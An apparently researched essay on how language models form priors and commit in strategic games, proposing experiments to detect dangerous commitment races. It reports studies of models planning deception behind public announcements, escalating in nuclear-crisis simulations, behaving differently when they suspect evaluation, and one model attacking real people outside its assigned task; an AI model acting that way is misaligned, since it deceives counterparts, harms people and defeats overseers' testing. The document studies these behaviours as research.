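The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for a number. A researcher can also measure how likely the model is to produce "yes" or "no" as its next word, or offer it options and infer what beliefs would justify its choices. In the Chicken game of Macé and colleagues, an agent should bind itself only if it puts the chance of an unresponsive rival below 10 per cent. If a model gives a probability of 30 per cent and binds itself anyway, it probably isn't basing its choice on that number.

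Probabilities also have to be coherent. The chances of rain and of no rain must add up to 100 per cent, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. A model could pass such checks within one conversation and start the next with different numbers, so passing them is weak evidence of a stable prior, though failing them is more informative.

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths proposed a less direct method. Suppose a researcher wants a model's prior about the share of drivers who never swerve. She picks any share *h*, simulates ten drivers from it, shows the model only those ten drivers, *d*, and asks it to estimate the share. She then simulates ten new drivers from its estimate, *h*′, and repeats the process many times. If the model draws each estimate from the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives it, its prior reproduces itself from one round to the next:

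Σ P(*h*) P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*′ | *d*) = Σ P(*d*) P(*h*′ | *d*) = P(*h*′),

where the first sum runs over *h* and *d* and the second over *d*. After enough rounds, the estimates are therefore spread out in the same way as the prior, whatever share she started with. Zhu and Griffiths tried this on GPT-4 with tasks that psychologists had already used on people, such as estimating proportions, and got priors that resembled human ones.

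The method works only if the model learns from examples as a Bayesian would. Falck and colleagues tested that assumption in the same year. A Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. Suppose a model gives the next driver a 30 per cent chance of keeping straight. If its forecast for the following driver would be 50 per cent after seeing the first keep straight and 25 per cent after seeing the first swerve, the average is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 25 = 32.5 per cent, so its forecasts are incoherent. Falck and colleagues found such violations in the models they tested. The chain of estimates might therefore converge without revealing any prior that the model uses elsewhere.

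In later work, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) report that language models overestimate how rational people are (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*). This bias could be dangerous in Chicken, because a model that has it will underestimate how many people would keep driving at a committed opponent, and so will bind itself too readily.

These expectations also depend on the stage of training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares models' predictions with 10,050 decisions that people made in four families of games, including 1,788 in a bargaining game where the money loses value with every round. According to its title, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant shifts its predictions towards how people ought to play and away from how they do play. The raw model and the assistant would then have different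 priors about the same opponent, and neither prior is obviously the one an updateless agent should use.

Rewording a question can have a similar effect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar they were to the other player before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some models cooperated significantly less when the researchers described differences instead of similarities, although a difference of 20 per cent should mean the same as a similarity of 80 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and a Qwen 3.5 model almost always defected when similarity wasn't mentioned, but began to cooperate when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that represented random noise. Anyone inferring a single belief about the partner from these choices would get a different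 answer for each wording.

### Which decision theory models endorse

Most tests of models' decision theories use variants of Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. Updateless choice also recommends taking only the closed box, because that is the better policy to have when the predictor makes its forecast.

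Of the 48 decision theorists counted in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73 per cent chose two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21 per cent chose one. Language models tend to choose one box, and in an informal poll every major model did.

The main systematic test is DTBench, a set of questions that Caspar Oesterheld largely wrote and that he and his colleagues first published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, 407 questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would score 40 per cent. Another 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Oesterheld and his colleagues found that models that scored better on the first set leaned more towards evidential decision theory on the second. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic saw the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the trend again in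 its decision theory evaluation.

The correlation between capability and evidential answers is now about 0.8 across developers. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.5 among OpenAI's. The reason for the difference is unclear, but one guess is that Anthropic trains on more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. If so, the more capable models' evidential answers may partly reflect their training text rather than their own reasoning.

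Evidential answers don't show that a model is updateless. Emery Cooper, who independently checked the DTBench questions, examined 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential theory, leaving out questions that mixed in other issues. On 13 of these, evidential theory agrees with its updateless version and with functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless choice. Only two of the 17 separate updateful from updateless choice. The rest of the benchmark seldom separates them either, so a model's overall score is very weak evidence about whether it would pay in counterfactual mugging after seeing the coin land heads.

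When researchers ask directly, models usually say they prefer the updateless family of decision theories. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 runs. This preference may depend on the prompt, however. In another test, Claude Fable took both boxes under the default prompt for Newcomb's problem, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Some of its answers evidently reflect deference to experts.

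A developer who trains a model to do well against other agents might also change its decision theory by accident. After reinforcement learning in games that resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, Kimi K2.6 changed 24 of its answers on DTBench's attitude questions from purely evidential to purely causal, and only two in the opposite direction.

A model could also endorse an updateless theory and fail to apply it. The informal poll in which every model took one box also asked about Sleeping Beauty, and every model gave heads a probability of one third on waking. With that probability, an updateful evidential agent in DiGiovanni's version of the problem accepts the bet that the scientists offer at each waking. But by Beauty's probabilities on Sunday, the policy of accepting loses $20 on heads and wins $10 in all on tails, so it is worth about

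½ × (−$20) + ½ × $10 = −$5,

so an updateless agent refuses. A model that claims to follow functional decision theory and then takes this bet is updateful in practice.

Stated attitudes can predict some kinds of behaviour but not others. In an experiment with five models, each model's preferences among various entities predicted when it would refuse to give advice about donations, but had no significant effect on how well it carried out agentic tasks. Tests of behaviour are therefore more useful than questions about theory for predicting commitment races.

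### Playing against a similar agent

In one such test, Kundu and colleagues gave nine models similarity scores from 0 to 100 per cent and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, cooperated more often as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached a threshold between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated seven times out of ten at 80 per cent similarity, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

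A similarity score doesn't fully determine what a model should do, because the model still has to guess how the other player will act when the two do not choose alike. Kundu and colleagues found that most models assumed the other player would then defect, while a few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. In Ann and Ben's game from earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *b* be the chance that the players match.

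| Assumption about a player who doesn't match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if *b* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It defects | 3*b* | 1 | 33% |
| It does the opposite | 3*b* | 5 − 4*b* | 71% |

If two models accept a score of 50 per cent, the one that makes the first assumption cooperates and the one that makes the second defects, so the assumption works like an arbitrary prior.

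Kundu and colleagues formalise the usual reasoning. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that each other player will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current strategy. This gives the ordinary equilibrium of game theory when *b* is 0, while at 1 all the players choose whichever common strategy is best for them. Similarity matters less with more players, because all of them have to make the same change. If *b* is 90 per cent, the chance that four independent partners all follow is only 66 per cent. In the experiments, too, models cooperated less in groups of more than two.

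The same reasoning can restrain an agent in Chicken. Suppose two drivers are both about to swerve, for a payoff of 0 each. Keeping straight gains 1 if the other still swerves, and loses 10 if the other makes the same change. Keeping straight is therefore worth (1 − *b*) − 10*b*, or 1 − 11*b*, which is negative when *b* exceeds about 9 per cent. Even slight similarity should deter these drivers. Kundu and colleagues found that in Chicken the score affected models' behaviour mostly when it was low, which fits this calculation, though their payoffs may have differed.

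So some current models may refrain from an aggressive move against a copy without consulting any earlier prior, as long as they treat their own choice as evidence about the copy's. But they may overestimate how similar another model is to them. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity, they systematically rated it as high.

### Announcements and contracts

A commitment works only if others understand it as one. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three frontier models did what they announced in six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted. The models planned most of their broken announcements in advance. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plan already contained the deviation more than 90 per cent of the time. The same model could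 be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another.

Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which produced a gap in their payoffs that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Populations playing the letter game of Flint Ashery and colleagues agreed on a convention within about fifteen rounds, but every player in that game gained by matching. Here, a model that treats announcements as cheap talk can profit from one that believes them, so it has less reason to change.

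None of these announcements restricted what a model could do next, but an older experiment came closer to real self-binding. In *FRP-38*, a project hosted by the research organisation Flashbots, agents could propose and sign contracts with automatic penalties. In a game about harvesting apples, GPT-4 agents several times proposed or accepted contracts that restricted the picking of nearby apples, even when there were plenty around them. They then picked the apples and incurred the penalty. GPT-3 and Claude agents declined contracts more often. The GPT-4 agents were willing to bind themselves but poor at foreseeing what they would want later. However, these models are several generations old, and the contracts were meant to protect a shared resource, whereas an agent in a commitment race binds itself to get a larger share.

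Researchers still have few tests in which binding choices build up over time. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) notes that most negotiation research treats offers as non-binding until someone accepts them. Games such as Diplomacy, in which players commit to moves, come closer to testing commitment, but only within the rules of the game.

### Nuclear crises

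Some evidence about threats comes from Project Kahn, a simulation in which language models lead two rival nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the rival could not tell that this had happened.

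| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turns on which action matched announcement | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
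| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the rival, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Conflict accelerated when both sides had a reputation for doing what they said.

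In terms of Chicken, an agent would gain little by binding itself against these models, because they rarely yielded. But the models could keep threatening rivals that also rarely yielded, which is how two committed drivers end up crashing. Payne's results therefore suggest that the models did not show the restraint that should follow from thinking rivals are likely to be unresponsive.

The models differed greatly in how they used announcements. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once the crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Gemini acted more aggressively than it had announced at all levels, and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

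GPT-5.2's behavior also changed most with the situation. Payne scored the severity of actions on a scale up to 1,000, where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2's highest score in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. On the second-last turn of one game, it announced a more severe action than it took. On the last turn, it announced a large nuclear campaign and carried it out, and an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had noted GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and forecast a conventional attack, so the sincere threat failed to deter it.

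Payne acknowledges that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. The sample is also small, with 14 appearances for each model. Because a model could always ignore its own announcement, the games measure bluffing and refusal to concede more directly than willingness to be bound. The models may also have suspected that the crisis was a test.

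Language models behave in nearly the opposite way in ordinary bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* finds that they default to concessionary offers that the other side is likely to accept, whereas people hold out for something closer to a fair exchange. Agents based on GPT-4o still earned about as much as people did. The contrast may be due to differences from Payne's models and rules, or a model's willingness to yield may depend on whether the prompt describes a trade or a war. A developer who saw a model concede over prices could not safely assume that it would also concede in a crisis.

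### Commitments that rule out a fallback

The Center on Long-Term Risk is testing for a more specific danger, that models will make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off. DiGiovanni lists the failures that the tests should detect. A model might recommend such a commitment, unprompted or at a user's request, or fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. It might misjudge whether something is an SPI even when given the definition, or refuse one because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. Like Kokotajlo's hurried agents, it might also commit itself in a high-stakes decision without looking into alternatives such as SPIs, even though it has the time and tools to do so.

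This research is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the first evaluations, gives no failure rates, and says that a staff shortage is holding the work back. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough view of which failures are unambiguously bad. The researchers plan to start with chats, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and eventually use simulations such as Project Kahn.

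DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that clear failures will appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. He has also found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, but a model can be bad at the theory and still seldom recommend a reckless commitment. A low failure rate would offer limited reassurance if the commitments were irreversible. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of making such a mistake in each negotiation has an 87 per cent chance of making it at least once in 200 independent negotiations.

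### Settling early without binding oneself

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use "commitment" in a different sense, to describe an agent that, while searching for documents to answer a question, adopts one interpretation early and lets it steer every later search. To measure this, they ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal activations across the ten runs. When the activations were more alike at the fourth step, the runs varied less in length (correlation −0.35).

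Much of this link arose because the runs had retrieved the same evidence, and it was no longer significant once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text the runs had read. The activations also looked about as similar when the model was consistently wrong as when it was right, so the measure detects stable behaviour and can't show that the model settled *too soon*. Telling the model to commit to a reasoning strategy made its runs 28 per cent less variable than adding neutral text of the same length did, but did not make its answers more accurate.

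This is very different from throwing out a steering wheel, because no rival sees that the agent has settled or adapts to it, and the agent can still change its mind at the next step. A driver who is sure that the road is empty may keep straight, but that certainty does not influence the oncoming car. However, an agent that settles early on a mistaken view of its rival and can also bind itself might make the mistake permanent.

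### Which kind of indeterminacy fits current models

If a prior must carry over from one situation to another, the evidence most clearly suggests that the models have none. A model with one fixed estimate of how its partner behaves should not change that estimate because a researcher describes differences instead of similarities. Incoherent learning from examples also suggests that the models lack a prior, though Falck and colleagues tested models that are now old. The models could still have a stable prior about some narrower subject that these experiments did not test.

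Within a single prompt, many models behave more like agents with arbitrary priors. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 switched abruptly from defecting to cooperating as the similarity score rose, as if each had a definite threshold, while GPT-5.4 mini never switched. Williams's account of mind-making would predict this behavior from agents with no settled view. If the account is right, lacking a prior gives agents little protection against a clash.

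Imprecise priors fit these results less well. Slight evidence should often leave an agent with imprecise beliefs unmoved, but three of Kundu and colleagues' models changed their play when they learned that a score existed but that nobody could tell them what it was. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every level, which looks more like the behavior of an agent whose beliefs permit both, but randomness would produce the same pattern.

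It is harder to say whether any model has a hidden prior. Gemini failed to predict what GPT-5.2 would do under a deadline, but the same failure could occur if GPT-5.2 had no definite prior to discover. Rivals may also be able to predict a model's behavior without finding its prior. A rival can download an open-weight model such as Gemma 4 and run it thousands of times on an imagined negotiation. That would reveal the model's habits, provided the rival could guess its opponent's instructions.

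These are inferences from separate experiments. Payne recorded forecasts but gave the models no way to bind themselves. The agents in *FRP-38* could sign binding contracts, but the project did not compare those contracts with probabilities the agents had stated beforehand. A model's choice to bind itself could therefore depend on beliefs that none of these tests has measured.

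## Measurements that would tell the two outcomes apart

Researchers could test how models' beliefs relate to their commitments by measuring both as the same models play a series of games. If an indeterminate prior eases a commitment race, a model should commit less often when it has little basis for judging its rival, and crashes should be rare. If it makes the race worse, the model should commit about as often as it otherwise would, but its reasons should vary with the wording, the training run or the developer, so rivals can't take them into account.

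The tests below use the payoffs from Chicken, in which yielding to a rival has a payoff of −1 and a crash has a payoff of −10. A model's switching point is how likely an unresponsive rival must be before the model yields instead of binding itself. For an agent that maximises its expected payoff, this is 10 per cent.

| Test | What researchers measure | Result that suggests a calmer race | Result that suggests a more dangerous race |
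| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vary the chance of a stubborn rival | The switching point, and how much it moves between wordings and runs | The model yields whenever the chance is unclear | The model switches sharply, but at a different point in each wording |
| Charge for delay | The highest fee the model will pay to learn more before it commits | Unclear odds make the model wait more often | Unclear odds make no difference, or make it hurry |
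| Pair separately trained models | How often each model commits and how often the pair clash | Models rarely commit, whoever they meet | Models often commit, and strangers clash more than copies when they divide a pie |
| Forecast a rival | The error in one model's estimate of another's switching point | Forecasts are accurate, or models that are hard to forecast hold back | Forecasts are poor, but models expect rivals to understand them |
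| Add reasoning or reading | The spread of switching points across models | Models converge on caution | The spread stays wide, or models converge on boldness |
| Train models in competition | Changes in all these results | Separate runs learn to hold back | Separate runs learn incompatible commitments |

### Finding the switching point

In the simplest version, the prompt gives the share of drivers who never swerve. Researchers raise this share in small steps and record many choices at each step. They then repeat the test in new conversations, with the instructions reworded and the options reordered.

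Researchers need to analyse each wording separately, because combining the results can make a model look hesitant when it acts decisively in every conversation. Suppose a model switches sharply at 4, 8, 12, 20 and 35 per cent in five wordings. When the stated chance is 10 per cent, it binds itself in three of the five, which gives a combined figure of 60 per cent.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found this pattern in matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. When the payoffs gave the first player no reason to prefer either option, Gemma 4 chose whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. It chose each option half the time overall only because Foster had listed each one first equally often.

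A useful control is to multiply every payoff by the same positive number, which leaves the game unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models still changed how often they cooperated, sometimes in opposite directions. If rescaling shifts a model's switching point as much as rewording does, the shifts probably have little to do with the model's beliefs about its rivals.

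Stating the chance of an unresponsive rival shows how a model uses a probability, but not which probability it would supply itself. A second version therefore leaves the chance out and varies the loss from a crash. If the loss is *D*, binding is the better choice while the chance of an unresponsive rival is below 1/*D*. A model that binds itself when the loss is 20 but yields when it is 25 acts as though that chance is between 4 and 5 per cent. If different wordings imply chances from 1 to 30 per cent, no single prior explains the model's choices. If the model yields under every wording unless a crash is hardly worse than yielding, it behaves like a worst-case agent with a very wide range of priors, and this behaviour would calm a race.

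### Paying to wait

The next test gives the model a choice between binding itself now and paying a fee to learn first whether its rival is responsive. Suppose 8 per cent of rivals are unresponsive. A model that binds itself now loses 0.8 on average. A model that waits can bind itself against responsive rivals and yield to the rest, for an average loss of 0.08. The information is therefore worth 0.72, and a model that turns it down when the fee is much lower than this binds itself too early.

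Researchers can turn this into a race by letting the rival bind itself during the delay with probability *r*, in which case the model has to yield. Ignoring any fee, waiting then costs

*r* + 0.08(1 − *r*),

which is less than 0.8 as long as *r* is below 78 per cent. A model that rushes to commit when *r* is only 20 per cent shows the haste that worried Kokotajlo.

To isolate the effect of unclear odds, researchers could tell the model in half the runs that 8 per cent of rivals are unresponsive, and in the other half only that the share is between 0 and 16 per cent, with no reason to favour any figure. A model that spreads its probability evenly over this range should treat both versions alike. A worst-case agent that couldn't learn more would bind itself in the first version but not in the second, where it would give up as much as 0.84 in payoff to learn more. If models commit early less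 often in the second version, that would be the most direct evidence that an indeterminate prior weakens commitment races.

A worst-case agent may hurry to commit before it learns something that would make its opinion less precise, such as which developer made its rival. Researchers should test this kind of information before they conclude that unclear odds make a model wait to commit.

### Pairing models that trained apart

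If two models choose independently and commit with probabilities *a* and *b*, both commit and crash with probability *ab*. Researchers can compare *ab* with the actual crash rate for copies of one model, models from separate runs of the same training process, and models from different developers.

Copies of a model may crash more often than they would if their choices were independent, because they tend to commit in the same situations. Two models that commit in exactly opposite situations never crash. The comparison requires many different situations, because on a single fixed prompt, two models that know nothing about each other will crash at the rate expected from independent choices, apart from chance.

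Models tested in Chicken should also be tested on dividing a pie, because different habits prevent crashes in Chicken but cause clashes over the pie. Another reason to use several games is that large differences between developers in one game may not appear in another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that cooperation rates across 25 models from seven developers ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, and that the developer was the best predictor of a model's rate. But when models from different developers had to divide something, their demands clustered between 0.32 and 0.51, however cooperative they were elsewhere.

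According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 models, competent models may fail to coordinate if different options stand out to each. Researchers can't infer such failures from one model's behaviour, so Shi and colleagues recommend testing the combinations of models that developers plan to deploy.

### Forecasting a rival

Researchers could tell one model which rival it faces and ask it to estimate the rival's switching point. They could ask again after showing it ten of the rival's past choices, and again after a hundred. A simple benchmark for these estimates is the average switching point of all the models.

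If forecasts beat the benchmark only when the forecaster has seen the rival's past choices, then only someone who can run a copy of the rival can discover its habits. Foster's results suggest that such copies would be useful. He split each model's replies at random, used one half to choose an opponent's best strategy, and tested that strategy on the other half. Against four of the six models, the opponent earned about 4 to 14 per cent more than it would have in equilibrium, even though the models could use a random-number generator.

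If the rival model's switching point moves with every rewording, no single estimate can be accurate. That would suggest the model has no prior, or constructs a new one each time, rather than having a hidden one.

Forecasts have to be very accurate to prevent crashes, because a hidden commitment to keep straight benefits an agent only if rivals discover it more than 90 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore also ask each model how accurately it expects rivals to predict its behaviour, and check whether its estimate is too high.

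### More reasoning and more reading

To test whether reflection makes models' switching points converge, researchers could measure those points after no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning. They could also have some models read essays in favour of updateless choice, others read essays against it, and a control group read unrelated text of the same length.

Researchers should measure how much each model's choices vary separately from how much choices differ between models. Reasoning made choices more deterministic in Foster's experiments. When Foster told Qwen3.8 to choose options with particular probabilities, its average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points once it could reason. Suppose two models each commit half the time and crash in 25 per cent of meetings. Reasoning could remove the variation within each model either by making both always commit, so that they always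 crash, or by making one always commit and the other always yield, so that they never crash.

Researchers can also vary the order in which models read the essays. If models reach the same switching point whichever essay they read first, the arguments may be making their views converge. If each model follows the last essay it read, its commitments depend on an arbitrary reading order. DiGiovanni notes that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, so researchers can't assume that longer reflection will fix a bad starting point.

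### Training against competitors

Finally, researchers could train many copies of one open-weight model and then repeat the other tests on each copy. Some copies would play competitive games against opponents that usually yield, others would play against opponents that usually don't, and a control group would train for equally long on tasks without opponents. Each group needs several training runs with different random seeds.

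If competition selects for restraint, agents in both competitive groups should learn to hold back. If it selects for commitment wherever opponents yield, agents in the first group should become more willing to commit than those in the second. It would be worrying if agents did well against their own training partners by insisting on particular terms, but then clashed with agents from other runs.

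Training can also change how a model thinks about being tested. OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, models reasoned more about how a scenario was graded or overseen, including in games. A model might therefore seem to have learned restraint when it has learned what graders reward. The control group helps only if its training encourages this kind of reasoning to the same degree.

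### How many models a test needs

Suppose researchers want to tell a crash rate of 25 per cent from one of 35 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent pairings they need in each condition is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.10² ≈ 325,

and a slightly more exact formula gives about 330.

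Repeated games between the same two models are not independent, however. Suppose researchers use ten pairs of models and play 33 games with each. If differences between pairs account for 30 per cent of the variation in crashes, the 330 games carry as much information as

330 / (1 + 32 × 0.3) ≈ 31

independent games. Playing more games with the same ten pairs would never raise this above 33. At 33 games per pair, researchers would need about 106 pairs to match 330 independent games.

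Even that is optimistic, because the pairs are not independent. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, but each model appears in 14 of them. Models from one developer may also be closely related. In Affonso's data, four of Anthropic's leading models had cooperation rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, so a fifth might add little information about models in general. The limit is therefore the number of separately trained models. Researchers can train many small models cheaply, but those models will share a training method and may differ from the systems that matter most.

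The same problem arises with prompt wordings. Foster collected 1,440 replies from each open-weight model for each role and payoff setting, but treated them as twelve clusters because they came from twelve versions of the prompt.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may hold back because it thinks someone is testing its restraint. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 per cent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure doesn't measure how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, a distinction cheema (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

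The effect can go in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In the study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, six models scored between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. Attempts succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

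In Chicken, a model that suspects a safety test might yield, while one that suspects a game theory test might calculate the threshold and commit to not yielding. Researchers could present the same game as a safety test, a mathematics problem and an ordinary purchasing task, then check whether the point at which the model switches from yielding to committing changes. OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than any particular crash rate.

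A reckless commitment can do harm even if the model making it believes the crisis is simulated. AISI investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people outside its assigned task during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in replications the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

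### Prompts, real commitments and future systems

A prompt can supply the prior that researchers are trying to measure. In Payne's nuclear simulations, the models' briefing described one leader as "unpredictable", which may have made an unresponsive rival seem more likely. Naming the game "Chicken" could similarly remind the model of the textbook advice to throw out the steering wheel. Varying the penalty for a crash without stating any odds avoids part of this problem, but any description of a rival still gives the model some information.

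Chat experiments may also fail to measure commitment. In one of Shi and colleagues' games, diners split a bill and each gains by ordering an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke nearly all their announcements. GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive meal, but Llama usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. A high rate of broken announcements is therefore weak evidence of aggression. A better test would let an agent deploy a subagent with instructions that nobody can change, and let the rival read those instructions only after a short delay, so that both could still lock in incompatible demands.

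Results may not carry over to later systems. In Affonso's games, cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation among Google's Gemini Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations. Researchers would have to repeat the tests for each generation, and even a steady trend might break when agents gain new ways to make binding commitments.

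### What no behavioural test can settle

Different beliefs can produce the same choice. A model that switches when the penalty for a crash is 20 might think there is a 5 per cent chance of an unresponsive rival. It might instead put the chance at 10 per cent and regard the crash as half as bad as the prompt states, or have an imprecise prior with an upper bound of 5 per cent and choose by the worst case. Testing the model in more games can rule out some of these explanations, but only if researchers assume that its beliefs and values stay the same from one game to the next, which is part of what they want to find out.

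Behaviour also can't show which prior an agent should have. Even if every model converged on a 5 per cent chance that a rival is unresponsive, they could all be wrong about a new kind of opponent. A model's refusal to give in to threats can't show whether it is following a policy that was best by some earlier prior or a habit that training happened to reward.

Researchers can observe a commitment only in situations that trigger it. Each of Kokotajlo's two AI systems would behave peacefully with any rival that shared its definition of bullying. Someone who tested them separately, with reasonable partners and modest stakes, might find no sign of conflict until the two met.
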